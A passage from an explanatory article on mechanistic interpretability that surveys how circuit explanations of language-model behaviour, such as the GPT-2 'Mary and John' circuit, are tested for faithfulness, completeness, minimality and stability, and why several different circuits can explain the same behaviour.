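Users can make graphs only for models that have transcoders. Hanna and colleagues list Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B as available in the browser. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna added Qwen3-1.7B with attention (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, 2026). The library covers more models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. It can also load transcoders that users have trained themselves.

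Training those transcoders is the main obstacle to covering a new model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor, and that a larger one for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. Making a graph takes much less computation once the transcoder exists, and people willing to run some code can do it for Gemma 2 2B on Google's free Colab service.

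## Testing whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour

Switching off a few nodes can show that the model needs them, but not that they are enough to produce the behaviour. To test that, researchers keep the proposed circuit, ablate the rest of the model and check whether it still ranks "Mary" above "John". Wang and colleagues did this for their 26 heads, but left the MLPs on. Their circuit uses each head only at certain token positions, which amounts to 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position.

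### Three criteria

Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit and $K$ a set of nodes inside the circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference over many prompts when average values replace everything outside $C$, and $C\setminus K$ is the circuit with $K$ ablated too. Wang and colleagues ask three things of a circuit:

$$\text{Faithfulness:}\quad |F(M)-F(C)|\ \text{is small}$$

$$\text{Completeness:}\quad |F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|\ \text{is small for every } K\subseteq C$$

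$$\text{Minimality:}\quad |F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|\ \text{is large for every } v \text{ in } C \text{ and some } K$$

A faithful circuit performs about as well as the whole model. A complete circuit also responds as the model does when the same nodes are turned off in both. A circuit that lacks the model's backup parts should fail this test. In a minimal circuit, every node affects performance, at least once some other nodes are turned off.

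The Mary circuit did well on faithfulness. Its average logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the model's value. It also passed the minimality test, though the threshold was low. For each head, the team found some set $K$ for which removing the head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

Completeness is harder to check because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, then whole classes of heads such as the name movers, and found only small gaps. They then ran a greedy search that added one node at a time to $K$ to maximise the gap. It found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole preference for the right name. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit therefore fails the strictest test, and the team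 could not identify what was missing.

The team also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, and found it about as faithful as the full one. Random and class-by-class knockouts revealed much more easily that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. A user who relied on faithfulness alone would have had no reason to look for the other 13 heads.

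### A faithful circuit with a missing backup

Niels and Iván, in *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*, give a small example of how this happens. Node A does the first half of a task, and node B1 does the second. Node B2 could also do the second half, but B1 suppresses it. The score is 1 for the whole task and 0.5 for either half alone.

Suppose a researcher finds A and B1 and stops there. The table compares this circuit with the full model:

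| Nodes switched off | Full model (A, B1, B2) | Circuit (A, B1) | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first row is the faithfulness test, which the circuit passes perfectly. The problem appears in the third row, where B1 is removed. The model uses B2 instead, but the circuit can't because it doesn't include B2.

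Niels and Iván think you can argue either way about whether a circuit should have to include its backups. B2 contributes nothing in a normal run, so an explanation of one prediction could reasonably omit it. But someone who wants to remove the behaviour from the model would need to know about B2.

The formulas can also give odd results. Suppose node A does a task alone, while two other nodes always output +1 and −1 and cancel out. Removing either of those two ruins the answer, so the circuit of all three nodes counts as minimal, although A by itself works just as well. The circuit of A and the +1 node counts as incomplete, but removing the +1 node makes it complete. Testing the removal of groups of nodes would show that the three-node circuit isn't minimal. The completeness formula also doesn't test whether adding a node would help, because it only involves removing nodes from the circuit.

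### One circuit, many scores

The 87% figure depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then rescored the Mary circuit, changing one choice in the method at a time.

The largest change came from ablating edges instead of nodes. Wang and colleagues described a circuit with particular connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads. This leaves every connection between the remaining heads in place, including ones outside the circuit, such as those from the previous token heads straight to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues cut those connections too, the average score rose to nearly 150%, according to their post, also called *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are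 Not Robust*. The circuit as described therefore matches the model less well than the looser version that scored 87%.

Other choices had smaller effects:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Use values from single prompts instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average the replacement values over more prompts | Higher |
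| Use only sentences that mention John before Mary | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

A plausible explanation for the third row is that an average over only a few prompts still contains traces of their particular names, which could push the model towards a wrong answer. Averaging over more prompts makes these traces negligible.

Two other circuits were just as sensitive. One lets a small model fill in the documentation of a Python function. It chose the right word on 58% of prompts, slightly better than the full model's 56%, but its score fell sharply when the test respected the token positions that the circuit specifies. The other retrieves which sport a famous athlete plays. Its accuracy dropped to zero when values from other prompts replaced the averages, because each of those prompts named an athlete from a different sport and so supplied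 a wrong answer. (The researchers who found that circuit wanted to locate where the model retrieves the fact, so this doesn't refute them.)

Miller and colleagues argue that these methods can disagree without one being right and the others wrong. They use tiny transformers whose weights other researchers had compiled from a known program, so the true computation is known. In one of them, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Replacing the connection's values with those from another prompt preserves the information, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the positions is part of the task. Similarly, a circuit tested with zero ablation has to work out that a name comes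 next and then pick Mary, while one tested with averages over similar sentences only has to pick Mary.

Miller and colleagues recommend matching the test to the claim where possible, so a circuit described by its edges should be tested by ablating edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models. Keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components, rather than only the chosen connections, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. This looser test gave higher scores here but a lower score for the Mary circuit, so there is no simple correction from one kind of score to the other.

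### How a score can pass 100%

A faithfulness percentage divides the circuit's logit difference between the right and wrong names by the full model's. It can easily exceed 100%, because some parts of the model push the output towards the wrong name, and ablating them raises the score.

Very large percentages usually come from prompts on which the full model barely favours one answer over the other. If the model favours Mary by only 0.01 and the circuit favours her by 1, the circuit scores 10,000% on that prompt. Miller and colleagues found prompts with even higher scores.

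The order of averaging matters for the same reason. Here are two invented prompts:

| | Model | Circuit | Percentage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First prompt | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| Second prompt | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 2.75 | 2.75 | 190% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided the circuit's average by the model's, which here gives exactly 100%. Averaging the two percentages gives 190%. The first method is less sensitive to prompts where the model's logit difference is close to zero, but it lets errors in opposite directions cancel, so this circuit scores 100% without matching the model on either prompt.

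The real circuit also matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which published circuits differ most from their models. The Mary circuit and the Python circuit both behaved differently from the full model on some ordinary examples of their own tasks.

Circuits made of sparse features have the same problem with scores. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one such circuit in a small model and 0.07 for another in a larger model, where 1 would match the full model. Adding more features moved the scores towards 1, slowly and unsteadily. A score well above 1 is no better than one well below it, because it means the circuit is missing something that normally restrains the behaviour.

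### Prompts that should break the algorithm

Even a score near 100% applies only to the kind of prompt the researcher tested. Under the three-step algorithm for the Mary task, the model discards any name that appears twice, so it should fail when both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues tried such prompts on the full model but not on the circuit. The model usually still gave the right answer, though with less confidence.

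Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, did. One of their prompts inserts "Mary was happy" before the part where John gives the drink, so that both names appear twice. Another adds a further sentence about Mary, so that her name appears three times and John's twice. They used 200 prompts of each kind:

| Times Mary appears | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
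|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model does worse on the task with each extra mention of Mary, as one might expect if repeating a name makes the model less likely to choose it. The circuit's performance barely changes. It does well even on prompts where the algorithm attributed to it has no way to choose the right name.

The team traced this to the ablation. In the original sentences only John's name repeats, so the heads that detect repetition matter only at the second "John". The published circuit includes them there, and the test replaces their outputs at all other positions with averages. In the new sentences "Mary" repeats too, and the full model detects this, but the test has removed that signal. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive a repetition signal only for John, the wrong answer, and steer the name movers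 away from him.

Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, because S2 is the usual shorthand for the second mention of the subject, John. The effect is clearest in head 8.6, which attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary" in the isolated circuit. The original sentences don't show the effect because they have no second "Mary".

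Restoring the missing signals brings the circuit much closer to the model. Adding 10 edges from the second "Mary" reduced the circuit's logit difference from 2.72 to 1.62, which is 77% of the model's. For sentences that mention Mary three times, the circuit with 20 extra edges had a logit difference 79% as large as the model's. Neither version needed new heads. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That seems fair for the list of heads, although they started from the published circuit, which makes a complete overlap more likely. The conclusion is much less true of the three-step algorithm, which can't explain why the model still prefers Mary.

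This is partly because two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model. The model also does better when Mary comes first in the sentence, and head 2.2, a previous token head, attends much more to whichever name came first. How the model chooses which repeated name to suppress is still not fully clear.

Variengien, one of the researchers who found the circuit, later tested it with causal scrubbing. This stricter method swaps in activations from other prompts wherever the swap shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. His best guess was that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths for explaining the task, but that many more paths matter and nobody has a short way to describe them.

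### When the score prefers the worse circuit

People often use faithfulness to choose between candidate circuits, and automated search methods use it to decide which connections to keep. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, a paper from October, tested whether it picks the better of two circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. Then they checked on 100 new prompts how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model. (For a task about years that must be greater than a starting year, they counted valid answers instead.)

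In the first experiment, no search was involved. The team took published circuits and made variants by swapping some of their connections for others. These are the percentages of pairs in which the more faithful circuit did worse on the new prompts:

| Replacement value when measuring faithfulness | Mary task | "Greater than" task |
|---|---:|---:|
| From another prompt | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| Average | 24.7% | 6.2% |
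| Zero | 19.5% | 53.4% |

With zero ablation on the "greater than" task, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was the better one slightly less than half the time. When the choice was wrong, the chosen circuit was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points. Circuits from four automated search methods had the same problem. Even when ablation used values from other prompts instead of zeros, the worse circuit scored higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method.

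Geng and colleagues call this an objective-level recovery gap. A search can achieve its objective, a high faithfulness score, and still reject a better circuit that it has already found. They attribute the gap to "context distortion". The circuit's heads still receive input from the rest of the model, and ablation changes that input. A circuit may therefore score well because it works on the altered input rather than because it does what the model normally does. S2 Hacking looks like an example.

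To test the explanation, the team took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the normal signals from outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, this reversed the ranking on both the original and new prompts. The search tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, and some sets restored most of the missing input, so finding one that worked isn't very surprising. Restoring about 5% of the missing input was enough in 60 of the pairs, which is more impressive.

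Many of the wrong rankings involved circuits that performed almost equally well. In the first experiment, when the replacement values came from other prompts, the wrongly chosen circuit was typically only one percentage point worse than the better one, compared with 14 for zero ablation. The team's measure of which circuit is better is also limited, because it too relies on ablating the rest of the model. It can show that one circuit reproduces the model's answers more often, but not that the circuit is the true mechanism.

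### Six tests in one library

If no single score is reliable, it makes sense to use several. CircuitKIT, a Python library released in July 2026, does this automatically. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe its six tests:

1. **Patching:** does the circuit still work when everything outside it takes values from a contrasting prompt?
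2. **Ablation:** does it still work when zeros or averages replace everything outside it?
3. **Stability:** does a new sample of prompts lead to the same circuit?
4. **Robustness:** does the score survive paraphrases, added distractions and other changes to the prompts?
5. **Baselines:** does it beat random circuits of the same size, and circuits chosen for their large weights?
6. **Generalisation:** does it work on a related task?

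The first two share a formula:

$$\frac{y_{\text{circuit}}-y_{\text{corrupt}}}{y_{\text{clean}}-y_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Here $y$ is usually the logit difference. The "clean" value comes from the full model on the normal prompt, and the "corrupt" value comes from the full model on the contrasting one. These percentages aren't comparable with those from Wang and colleagues. Suppose the model favours Mary by 3.5 on the normal prompt and John by 3.5 on the contrasting one. A circuit with no preference for either name would score 50% with this formula and 0% with theirs.

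The tests often give different results for the same circuit. On the Mary task in GPT-2 small, circuits from three related search methods all scored a perfect 1.000 on patching, but 0.883, 0.698 and 0.217 on ablation with zeros. These circuits are also far larger than a hand-built one, because the setting used removes only about 30% of the model's parts.

A circuit for refusing harmful requests in a small Qwen model recovered 85% of the refusal behaviour under patching, but with zeros in place of the rest of the model, it leaned towards complying with those requests. Someone who saw only the 85% score might assume that preserving this circuit would preserve the refusals.

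CircuitKIT's generalisation test could be misleading on the Mary task. It runs the circuit on a related task, which uses two-sentence prompts about the same kind of exchange, and by default divides the result by the circuit's result on the old task. With Nainani and colleagues' numbers, the original circuit would score 0.87 (2.72 ÷ 3.12) on the prompts that mention Mary twice. It would score 1.02 on those that mention her three times, which looks perfect even though the full model's logit difference has fallen by almost two thirds. The comparison has to include the full model's result on the new prompts.

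### What a browser user can test

A browser tool is good at switching off parts of a circuit but not at switching off everything else. A faithfulness test on the Mary sentence would have to ablate nearly all of its half a million nodes at once. The table compares what someone could reasonably do by hand with the full version of each test:

| Test | By hand in a browser | Full version |
|---|---|---|
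| Faithfulness | Not practical | Code to ablate everything outside the circuit, and a set of prompts |
| Completeness | Switch off part of the circuit and see whether the model copes | The same ablation in the isolated circuit, for many subsets |
| Minimality | Switch off one more head while similar heads are off | The same comparison inside the isolated circuit |
| Sensitivity to the replacement value | Zero only, in the Transformer Debugger | Code, and reference prompts for averages or other values |
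| New kinds of prompt | Yes, one at a time | Many prompts, with scores for both the circuit and the model |
| Random baseline | Switch off a few random nodes | Many random circuits of the same size |

The half of the completeness test that works in a browser can show that a circuit is incomplete. If the model still answers correctly with all the circuit's name movers switched off, the circuit is missing an important route. However, a large drop in performance doesn't show that the circuit is complete, because the user can't see how the isolated circuit would have responded.

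(The "completeness" score of an attribution graph is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' criterion.)

Trying new prompts is probably the best use of a browser user's time. They can add "Mary was happy" to the sentence, see how far the logit difference falls and check whether head 8.6 now divides its attention between the two names. This test runs the full model, so S2 Hacking can't affect the result. It tests the explanation of what the heads do, but not whether the listed heads are enough to reproduce the behaviour.

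The tests that need code now need only a little. CircuitKIT can find a circuit for the Mary task in GPT-2 small and run all six tests in four lines of Python, and it supplies the prompts. It can also run from a settings file with no Python, though the user still has to install it and type commands in a terminal. For a new task, the user needs to provide a table of example prompts and answers. Most of its search methods also need a contrasting version of each prompt, which the library can sometimes generate by swapping names or other words.

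## Whether another circuit would explain it as well

More than one circuit for the same behavior can pass a test of faithfulness. In statistics, a quantity is non-identifiable if even unlimited data wouldn't determine its value. Some interpretability researchers now think circuits have the same problem.

### Two circuits in one small network

An invented network shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, which are each 0 or 1, and it should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This function is called exclusive or, or XOR. The network has four hidden units:

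- A is 1 if at least one input is 1.
- B is 1 if both inputs are 1.
- C is 1 if only $x$ is 1.
- D is 1 if only $y$ is 1.

The output is 1 whenever $A-B+C+D$ is above 0.5.

| $x$ | $y$ | $A-B$ | $C+D$ | Sum | Output |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a researcher keeps A and B and sets C and D to zero, the network still gets every answer right. The same is true if they keep C and D and set A and B to zero. The two circuits share no hidden units, and each fails if it loses either of its units. A and B compute "at least one, but not both", while C and D compute "only $x$, or only $y$".

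Switching off one unit at a time is misleading here. Turning off only A, C or D changes none of the four answers, but without B the network gets the last row wrong, because nothing cancels A. B can't compute XOR alone, but a user might conclude from these results that it does. Wang and colleagues' completeness test is more useful. With A and B off, the full network still works but the circuit of A and B doesn't, so this circuit is incomplete.

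Even a user who has settled on A and B can describe them in more than one way. The output might compute "A and not B" or "A differs from B". These descriptions disagree only when A is 0 and B is 1, which never happens in a normal run. Forcing the units into that state would favour "A and not B", but that evidence would come from a state the network never enters by itself.

### Counting every explanation

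In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks on Boolean functions like this one, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. In one XOR network, 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had about 536 logical readings on average. That makes roughly 45,000 circuit-reading pairs, and larger networks had more.

The team also worked in the other direction, starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for parts of the network that behave like its steps. They found that several algorithms fitted the same network, and that the steps of one algorithm could be matched to the network in several places.

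Counts like these can exaggerate the number of different methods. The invented network has six perfect circuits by the same standard, but four of them just add unnecessary units to one of the two minimal ones. Some of the 85 may be padded in the same way. Tiny networks trained on a single function may also be a poor guide to language models, which have to use the same parts for many tasks.

An explanation may not have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that one could pragmatically accept any explanation that helps predict or control the model. That seems reasonable for steering a model, but less so for finding out why it made a particular decision, since two incompatible explanations can't both be correct.

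### The same search on different prompts

Nobody can check every possible circuit in a language model. Researchers instead repeat an automated search under slightly different conditions and compare the results. A common measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

$$J=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

Two circuits with 100 connections each, 72 of them shared, have an index of 0.56.

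In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first released in October 2025, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) started one step earlier, with the effects of individual connections. On GPT-2 small, they measured each connection's effect exactly by swapping in its value from a contrasting prompt. The effect varied widely between prompts for the same task, with a standard deviation often close to half the average. If a connection's average effect is 1.0, effects of 0.5 and 1.5 on individual prompts would be unsurprising. Fast gradient estimates varied even more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the average.

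The team then ran automated searches on three tasks (the Mary task, subject–verb agreement and "greater than") in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. To resample the data, they drew prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and searched again. They did this 100 times. They also tried fresh sets of prompts and paraphrases:

| What changed | Average overlap between circuits | How often a circuit's answer differed from the model's |
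|---|---:|---:|
| Resampled prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| New sets of similar prompts | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Oddly, reshuffling the same prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing them did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable than the exact list of connections. The rows aren't quite comparable, though, because the team didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts.

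Changing the search settings could matter even more. On the "greater than" task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one choice of settings gave a circuit of 10 connections and another gave 28, with only three in common. Yet the two circuits differed from the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts. This looks a lot like the XOR network, although the two circuits may fail on different prompts. The Mary task is less convincing evidence of rival explanations, because none of the circuits the team compared explained this model well. They all differed from it on at least 69% of prompts.

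The team distinguishes unstable searches from non-identifiability, where the model contains several circuits that work equally well. Better estimates and more prompts would reduce noise, but they wouldn't resolve non-identifiability. The results are consistent with both explanations. As a tentative standard, the team suggests calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

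### Different connections, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues found a case in which the differences between circuits seem harmless. In their copying task, the input is a sequence such as "A B C D", some other tokens and then "A B C", and the model has to produce "D". Four conditions each used tokens from one frequency band, from rare to common in the training data, and a fifth used a natural mixture. They ran three searches for each condition in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

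The circuits for rare tokens were larger, and circuits from different bands had different connections. However, connections that the search had found for only one band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The models also still performed well when the team exchanged internal activations between bands. Comparing only the diagrams could therefore mislead someone into thinking that the model copies rare words in a different way from common ones. The team calls this mismatch between the diagrams and the test results phantom specialisation.

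Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits that did the same thing. The team attributes this to each search picking one of many interchangeable circuits. When either of two connections works without the other, a tiny difference in scores can decide which one the search removes.

Tests that find no difference are only convincing if they can detect one, so the team trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different parts of these models, and the tests correctly detected a difference. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave the same pattern as the copying task. The team didn't look for specialisation by token position or by features inside a component, so the bands could still differ in those ways.

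### Early layers or late layers

Mahale (2026) reached a less comfortable conclusion in *Explanation Multiplicity*, which asks whether two competent analysts using the same tool with different but defensible settings would write the same thing about the same model. The study concerns the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work.

Using GPT-2 small and the Mary task, Mahale varied seven choices, including the ablation method, the contrasting prompts, the performance metric and the cut-off for circuit size. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's criteria. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how widely the circuit spreads.

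The typical pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and two randomly chosen combinations of the seven choices led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) was that a widely spread circuit in the early layers produces the behaviour, and the next most common (28%) was that a sparse circuit in the late layers does. Standardising the metric, the most influential choice, only lowered disagreement to 59.4%.

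Much of the disagreement came from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Size also distorted the comparison with chance. Random circuits of matching sizes gave different statements 67.7% of the time, so the search seemed to do worse than random selection. But a random circuit with more than about 1,000 connections touches every head and MLP in the model, which always leads to the same statement. With size held fixed, circuits from the search still gave different statements 27.5% of the time, but random ones did so 42.3% of the time, so the search finds something real about the model.

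Mahale also tested whether the circuits are interchangeable, as Bayat Makou and colleagues would suggest. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits differ in what they do as well as in their structure.

This doesn't amount to thousands of rival explanations. About a third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and the smallest circuits got about half of the prompts right, no better than guessing between two names, so they don't explain how the model does the task. Kappa stayed low for the larger circuits too, but the best of these were right about 95% of the time, which leaves few errors to compare.

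Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the input tokens, while Mahale mostly changed the method. Miller and colleagues showed that a different ablation can change the task itself. I therefore think changing the prompts often swaps one set of interchangeable connections for another, while changing the method can also change what the circuit is supposed to explain. The Bayat Makou and Mahale studies each mainly cover one task, so this may not hold in general.

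### Eighteen neurons and the Lion King

The same question arises when researchers choose a group of neurons and show that removing it changes an answer. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers can understand most neurons in modern language models directly, without sparse autoencoders. One of the essay's examples is a riddle about the Pride Lands, the kingdom in *The Lion King*. Yavuz reports that Qwen3-32B normally answers "Scar" but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed a "Lion King" group of 18 neurons, which it had found in an attribution graph. The probability of "Scar" was then 24%, compared with 91% when 18 random neurons from the same layers were removed instead.

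This is good evidence that the group matters. It doesn't show that the model needs all 18 neurons, or that no other group would have the same effect. The essay also doesn't report how Goodfire chose the group's size or what it replaced the activations with.

In a separate experiment from the one on capital cities, Yavuz tested three smaller models on questions that take two steps to answer. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz took 12 neurons with large effects and copied their activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the last token of the full question. The answer counted as flipped if the model then ranked "Simba" above "Scar".

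Yavuz wrote 20 such chains and used the 10 or 11 that each model could solve with enough confidence. With 12 neurons there are 4,096 possible subsets, and Yavuz tested all of them for every chain. The last two columns give the fall in the right answer's lead as a multiple of the original lead, so anything above 1 is a flip:

| Model | Chains flipped by all 12 neurons | Median size of smallest subset that flips | Flipped chains where two separate subsets each work | Typical effect on own chain | Typical effect on other chains |
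|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 | 1.52 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 2 | 7 of 10 | 1.89 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 2 | 7 of 8 | 1.82 | 0.11 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. For the Lion King question, the smallest subsets that worked had 4, 8 and 7 neurons in the three models. Some other chains needed only one neuron.

The right answer's original lead strongly influences whether a group looks unique. Suppose that four neurons each lower the lead by 1.2 and that their effects add up. If the lead is 2, any two of them can flip the answer, so there are separate pairs that both work. If the lead is 4, it takes all four of the same neurons, and the group looks indispensable. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate subsets worked in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a lead below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead.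 Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact split deserves some caution.

The groups were fairly specific to their own question, with similar effects when Yavuz rephrased it but weak effects on other chains. When Yavuz gave the 12 neurons values from an unrelated two-step question, the lead still typically fell by 85% to 92%. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the right answer, so the specificity doesn't mean that these neurons store "Simba".

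Yavuz didn't test Goodfire's 18 neurons, and the results neither confirm nor refute what Goodfire found. The models Yavuz tested were at most about a twentieth the size of Qwen3-32B, and each subset is the smallest only among subsets of the 12 neurons that Yavuz had selected.

Larger models might well have more alternative circuits. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Yavuz's small subsets don't necessarily contradict this. Models of this size often answer two-step questions with the intermediate name anyway, so a small change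 may be enough to produce that answer.

### Circuits that survive a change of examples

One remedy is to keep only the parts of a circuit that the search finds again and again. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this idea into a method with a mathematical guarantee:

1. Start with a set of example prompts and delete each one at random with probability $p$.
2. Run any circuit search on the prompts that remain.
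3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each connection appears.
4. Keep a connection if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and rule it out if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise, abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

The guarantee concerns edits to the original set, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. If someone makes $r$ edits, the random deletion removes all the edited examples with probability at least $p^r$. In those cases the search sees exactly what it would have seen before. The edits can therefore change a connection's share of the votes by at most $1-p^r$. A connection with a share above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as

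$$\tau-(1-p^r)\ge 0.5$$

and solving for $r$ gives the number of edits that the guarantee covers:

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

With $\tau=0.95$ and $p=0.6$, this is one edit. With $p=0.99$ it is 59, but each search then uses only about 1% of the examples, so the method needs a large set. The software estimates the shares from a limited number of runs, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

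The certified circuits were also smaller. On the Mary task in GPT-2 small, the circuit from the ordinary search needed 30% of the model's connections to reach 100% accuracy, and the certified circuit needed 12.9%. By Mahale's count, GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so even the certified circuit would have about 4,000.

The guarantee covers only the choice of examples. A different search method, ablation or metric could give a different certified circuit. The guarantee also doesn't rule out another circuit that works equally well. In the XOR network, a search that always returned A and B would get a unanimous vote, and the certificate would be valid even though C and D work just as well. The proof supports the claim that the circuit doesn't depend on a few particular examples. This is narrower than the claim by Anani and colleagues that their circuits provably reflect the concept under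 study and not accidents of the data.

### One person with one prompt

Most of these results come from automated searches, and only some apply to a person who tries one sentence in a browser tool and stops once they find a satisfying explanation.

Rival circuits are just as possible when a user searches by hand, because their existence depends on the network. Suppose the user gives the XOR network the inputs $x=1$ and $y=0$. A and C are both active and contribute equally to the output, while B and D are at zero and get no score. A user who opens A first will find a unit that detects whether either input is on, while a user who opens C first will find one that detects $x$ alone. Both explanations fit the prompt, so neither user has a reason to keep looking.

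The variation between prompts also matters when circuits are found by hand, because Méloux and colleagues found it with exact interventions on GPT-2 small before any circuit search. The effect of ablating a head may vary widely between prompts, so a user who tests one sentence has only one measurement of it. The *Transformer Debugger*'s estimates of total effect rely on gradients, so they could be noisier than exact interventions. But they estimate the effect of setting nodes to zero, while the study replaced the values of connections with values from another prompt, so its exact figures may not apply.

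I would put much less weight on the low overlap figures. An automated search accepts or rejects thousands of weak connections, and tiny changes in score can change the borderline decisions. A person usually reports a dozen or so strong nodes, which should be more stable. In the Mary task, eight prompts were enough to reveal the main groups of heads. People also use evidence that an automated search doesn't, such as where a head attends and what it does with random tokens, and this may rule out another circuit with an equally good score. I am less optimistic about neurons, since Li and Subramani found that the top neurons for one example mostly don't recur in others.

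In other respects a person may do worse than a program. A user chooses the sentence, the distractor, the order in which to open the nodes and when to stop. If several explanations would satisfy the user, they will tend to report the one they find first. None of the studies above measured how much this matters. Mahale's "analysts" were settings of a program, and real people might agree more often because they learned the same habits, or less often because they have more freedom.

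The user can look for a second circuit by switching off all the nodes in the first one together and, if the model still gets the answer right, tracing the answer again. It also helps to trace the answer separately on about ten sentences with different names and word orders, and keep the heads that appear in most of them. This second method is a crude version of the voting in Certified Circuits, without the guarantee.

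If two explanations remain, the user should look for a prompt on which they make different predictions. For example, swapping the order of the names shows whether a head attends to "Mary" or just to whichever name comes first. If no such prompt turns up, the user should claim only what the two explanations have in common. That might be that some late heads copy "Mary" from earlier in the sentence, without specifying which heads or how they find the name.

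## What people without a research background manage to do

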